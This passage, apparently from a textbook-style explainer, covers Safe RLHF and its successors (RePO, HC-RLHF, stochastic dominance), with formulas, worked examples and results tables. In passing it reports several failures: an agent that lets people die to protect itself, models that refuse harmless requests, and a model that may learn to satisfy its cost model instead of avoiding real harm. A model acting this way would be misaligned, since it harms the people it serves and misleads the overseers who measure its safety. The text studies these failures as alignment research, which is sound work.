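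Most of these dilemmas also give an agent less incentive to do harm than the text adventures do, because harming people earns no points. The agent gets 100 points for reaching its goal and loses a little for each step, so an agent that ignores the trolley mainly saves time. The exceptions are the scenarios where the agent loses 100 points if it sacrifices itself to save others. Without an ethical term, the agent tended to protect itself and let people die, but with the penalty it gave up its own safety and scored almost perfectly on the norms that protect humans.

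## Safe RLHF: language models trained with a reward and a cost limit

In the text adventures, the scoring system rewarded harm. A chat assistant can face a similar incentive, because the most useful answer to a dangerous question is often the most harmful one. The standard way to train such assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is based on people's judgments of the model's replies.

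RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from written examples. People compare pairs of its replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. It gives each reply y to a prompt x a score R(x, y), and the difference between two scores determines the prediction:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

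A reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The language model is then trained, usually with PPO, to write replies with high scores. A penalty on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model keeps the two close, because otherwise the language model may drift into odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

If annotators give only one overall preference, each has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaces these individual decisions with a limit on expected cost.

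### Judging help and harm separately

Annotators for Safe RLHF first labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. A reply counted as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The annotators then ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a well-organised answer ranks highest for helpfulness and a refusal ranks highest for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on a single overall preference.

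The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels train a cost model C, which has the following loss for each pair:

−ln σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − ln σ( s₁ · C(y₁) ) − ln σ( s₂ · C(y₂) )

Here y₁ is the more harmful reply, and s is +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term ranks the replies by harmfulness. The other two make zero the boundary by pushing the scores of harmful replies above it and those of harmless replies below it.

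### One round of training

Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping C(x, y) at or below zero for every reply to every prompt. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

maximise E[ R(x, y) ]  subject to  E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ −d

This is a CMDP in which an episode is one reply and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Both scores arrive with the last token. A round of training has five steps:

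1. Researchers assemble prompts. From the second round on, they also try to provoke the current model into harmful replies and add the prompts that succeed.
2. The model writes three to six different replies to each prompt.
3. Annotators label and rank the replies.
4. The reward and cost models learn from these judgements.
5. The language model trains on (R − λC) / (1 + λ), while the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ.

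The multiplier changes by the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

In the third round, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit on average cost was −3. An average cost of −1, which is 2 above the limit, would raise λ to about 1.08, and an average cost of −5 would lower it to about 0.92.

### The original results

The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. The model is tiny and outdated by 2026 standards. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of replies that annotators considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on test prompts, many of which were written to provoke harmful replies.

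Human evaluators also compared the models' replies directly, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The final model gained 364 points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

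Despite these gains, Safe RLHF may have sacrificed some helpfulness for safety. Alpaca-7B had received no RLHF, so training on the reward model alone might have made it more helpful still. The more relevant comparison is with ordinary RLHF on one overall preference per pair of responses, which made the model considerably more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed penalty, R − νC, using seven weights ν from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more and 0.5 or less improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 still produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations. This is a little surprising, because a fixed weight close to Safe RLHF's final multiplier should produce much the same model if training finds the optimum. The best weight may lie between the ones they tried, or adjusting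 the multiplier during training may produce a better model.

### When safe replies pay for unsafe ones

An expected-cost limit of zero ruled out all harm at the delivery robot's fork, but it rules out much less here because the cost model's scores can be negative. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies the limit even though the second reply is unsafe.

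Compensation can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose half of all users ask how to commit a crime and half ask a harmless question, and the possible replies have these invented scores:

| Question | Reply | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Instructions | 5 | 6 |
| Criminal | Refusal | −1 | −6 |
| Harmless | Answer | 2 | −1 |
| Harmless | Refusal | −1 | −8 |

If the model always answers both questions, its average cost is 2.5, which is above the limit of zero, so it has to refuse some of the time. Refusing the criminal question loses 6 points of reward and lowers the cost by 12, or half a point of reward per unit of cost. Refusing the harmless question loses 3 points and lowers the cost by 7, or about 0.43 points per unit. If we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the highest-reward policy within the limit therefore always gives the criminal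 instructions and refuses the harmless question about 71% of the time.

Peng and colleagues replace the cost with max(C, 0), which they call rectification. This penalizes unsafe replies but gives no credit for very safe ones. In the example, any penalty weight above 1 makes the model refuse the criminal question, and no weight makes it refuse the harmless one.

Peng and colleagues' algorithm uses every reply to train for helpfulness, but only unsafe replies to train for safety. The penalty weight rises with the average rectified cost and never falls. A language model usually gives every possible reply at least a tiny probability, so the average rectified cost is unlikely to reach exactly zero, and the weight could keep rising indefinitely. Peng and colleagues therefore cap the weight. Once it reaches the cap, the method penalises unsafe replies with a fixed weight.

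They compared their method, RePO, with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which learns directly from preference pairs for safety and then for helpfulness. The change in helpfulness is relative to the starting model:

| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe replies (cost model) | Safe replies (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
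| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

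When Llama 3.2 is trained with Safe RLHF, its safe replies clearly offset its unsafe ones in the average cost, which is almost 7 points below zero even though 23% of replies are unsafe. RePO reduces that share to less than 9% without lowering average helpfulness. However, these safety figures come from the cost model that RePO trained against, so the model may have learned to satisfy that cost model in particular. GPT-4, which judged replies to a largely different set of prompts, rated 28% and 31% of RePO's replies unsafe but still ranked RePO first on both models.

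### Whether the cost model measures harm

All these limits apply to the cost model's score, which can be wrong. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified 85 to 96% of test replies correctly as safe or unsafe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the Safe RLHF cost model's scores depend more on alarming words than on meaning. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the reply was to call a locksmith or wait, and the cost model scored it as unsafe. It also gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Errors like these penalise a language model for explaining why it refuses.

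Pandit and colleagues also blame the rankings. If two replies are safe, the ranking term still pushes up the cost of the less safe one, possibly past zero. Six replies to a prompt produce 15 rankings but only six labels, so Pandit and colleagues expect the rankings to overwhelm the labels. This doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both labels again in every pair, so that six replies contribute 30 label terms. If all six are safe and the cost model is flexible enough to minimise this loss, none of them gets a cost above zero. The sensitivity to keywords is a stronger objection because it rests on actual errors.

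As a remedy, they train a classifier on labels alone, and its output matches human safety judgements about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had tried using a classifier's output as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The two groups used different data and training methods, so the disagreement is unresolved. The new classifier is also designed to ignore intent, and annotators labelled any information that could help a wrongdoer as unsafe in its training data. This rule is simple to apply, but it could make a model refuse legitimate questions about medicine or computer security.

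Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty too, but they rectify the average cost instead of the cost of each reply:

maximise E[ R ] − λ · max( E[ C ] − d, 0 )

Here d is the limit itself. With costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, this penalty is zero, so safe replies can still compensate for unsafe ones. The paper acknowledges that the method enforces safety on average, not for each reply. Its theorem guarantees that the excess over the limit stays below any chosen margin if λ is large enough, but the experiments use a moderate λ, and the paper doesn't calculate the size the theorem requires. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

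### Limits with a stated confidence

Even an average limit can fail on new prompts, because training measures the average on a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test before anyone uses the model. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest with a deliberately strict limit. It then calculates an upper bound on the average cost from the m prompts it set aside:

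U = average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m

The number t depends on the confidence the designer wants, and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If U is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and a limit of zero, the measured average would have to be about −0.2 or lower for the model to pass at 90% confidence.

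The 90% refers to the whole procedure, which returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit at most one time in ten. It doesn't mean that 90% of replies are safe, and because the limit applies to the average, low-cost replies can still offset harmful ones. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, an assumption that fails as soon as people look for ways around the model's refusals.

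Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without the labels. A ranking depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful, and a guarantee that the average score stays below zero is hard to interpret.

In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was unsafe by its own measure. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In single runs with Llama 3.2 3B, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two models' replies to 100 test prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's reply more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30, and HC-RLHF's more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on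 29. The rest were ties.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, replaces the limit on average cost with first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution of costs dominates another in this sense if the share of replies above any given cost is no higher in the first than in the second. A model can't satisfy this condition by offsetting a few terrible replies with many very safe ones. A weighted version controls a family of risk measures that includes the average of the worst tenth, which Singh and colleagues used in Craftax. Dominance compares shares of replies rather than individual prompts, so a model could still become safer on one question and more dangerous on another.

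Other successors aim mainly to make training simpler or less computationally demanding. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation because it needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. *SafeDPO* optimises an equivalent objective directly, without extra networks. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation. As with a shield, anyone who controls the software could presumably switch that adjustment off.

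### Refusing harmless requests

Strong safety training can make a model refuse requests that only sound dangerous. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two benchmarks that test for this problem, XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless prompts with risky wording. A question about how to kill a process on a computer would be a typical example.

The main results for Safe RLHF, RePO and HC-RLHF include helpfulness scores but no refusal rate for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Average helpfulness is a poor substitute because a model can answer most questions better while refusing more harmless ones. Pandit and colleagues report XSTest scores of 0.91 to 0.96 for their cost model. These scores indicate that the cost model can usually distinguish risky wording from real danger, but they don't measure how often the trained language model refuses.

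Rectification should help, since it removes the reward for being safer than necessary. But it can't help when the cost model is wrong. If the cost model wrongly scores the locksmith reply above zero, RePO penalises the reply as unsafe.

### What developers have disclosed

The experiments above used open models with at most seven billion parameters, and they provide little evidence about how the largest developers train their models. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported using prompts from adversarial testing during RLHF. These prompts are training data, and using them doesn't imply that either company trains with a cost limit.

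Accounts of how Meta trained Llama 2 differ. Dai and colleagues cite it as an example of weighting several reward models by hand. In the HC-RLHF paper, Chittepu and colleagues list it both among systems that combine two reward models heuristically and among those that use the safety model as a constraint. None of these descriptions shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta trained a released model as a CMDP with an adaptive multiplier.

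### From single replies to agents

Dai and colleagues list being restricted to single-turn conversations as a limitation of their method. The tests of RePO and HC-RLHF also score one reply to one prompt. A language model that uses tools can do harm through steps that each look innocent, such as copying customer records into a folder and later sharing the folder. A cost model that scores each message separately could miss such harm.

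Small risks also add up over a task, so limiting the risk of each reply does not limit the risk of the whole task to the same level. In the original tests, 2.45% of replies were harmful. If each step of a 50-step task independently had that chance of causing harm, the task would cause harm at least once about 71% of the time. The figure for ordinary tasks could be much lower, because the test prompts were unusually provocative.

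*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) uses a test called ToolEmu that scores whole tasks. One evaluator reads the full sequence of actions and results and judges the risks, such as lost money or privacy. Another judges how well the agent did what the user wanted. The paper studies agents that can quit a risky task, not agents trained under a cost limit. In principle, Safe RLHF could use such a score as its cost, but the agent would receive it only at the end of a task and would have to work out which step caused the problem.

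*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to longer interactions. It treats a conversation as a CMDP with no fixed end and proves that its algorithms converge to the best policy. It discounts the cost over time, so harm late in a long conversation counts less than harm early on.

Methods of this type learn partly by collecting feedback on slightly altered policies, which may break the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used during training to meet all the limits and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. This matters little when only paid annotators read the replies, but much more when an agent learns while working for real users.
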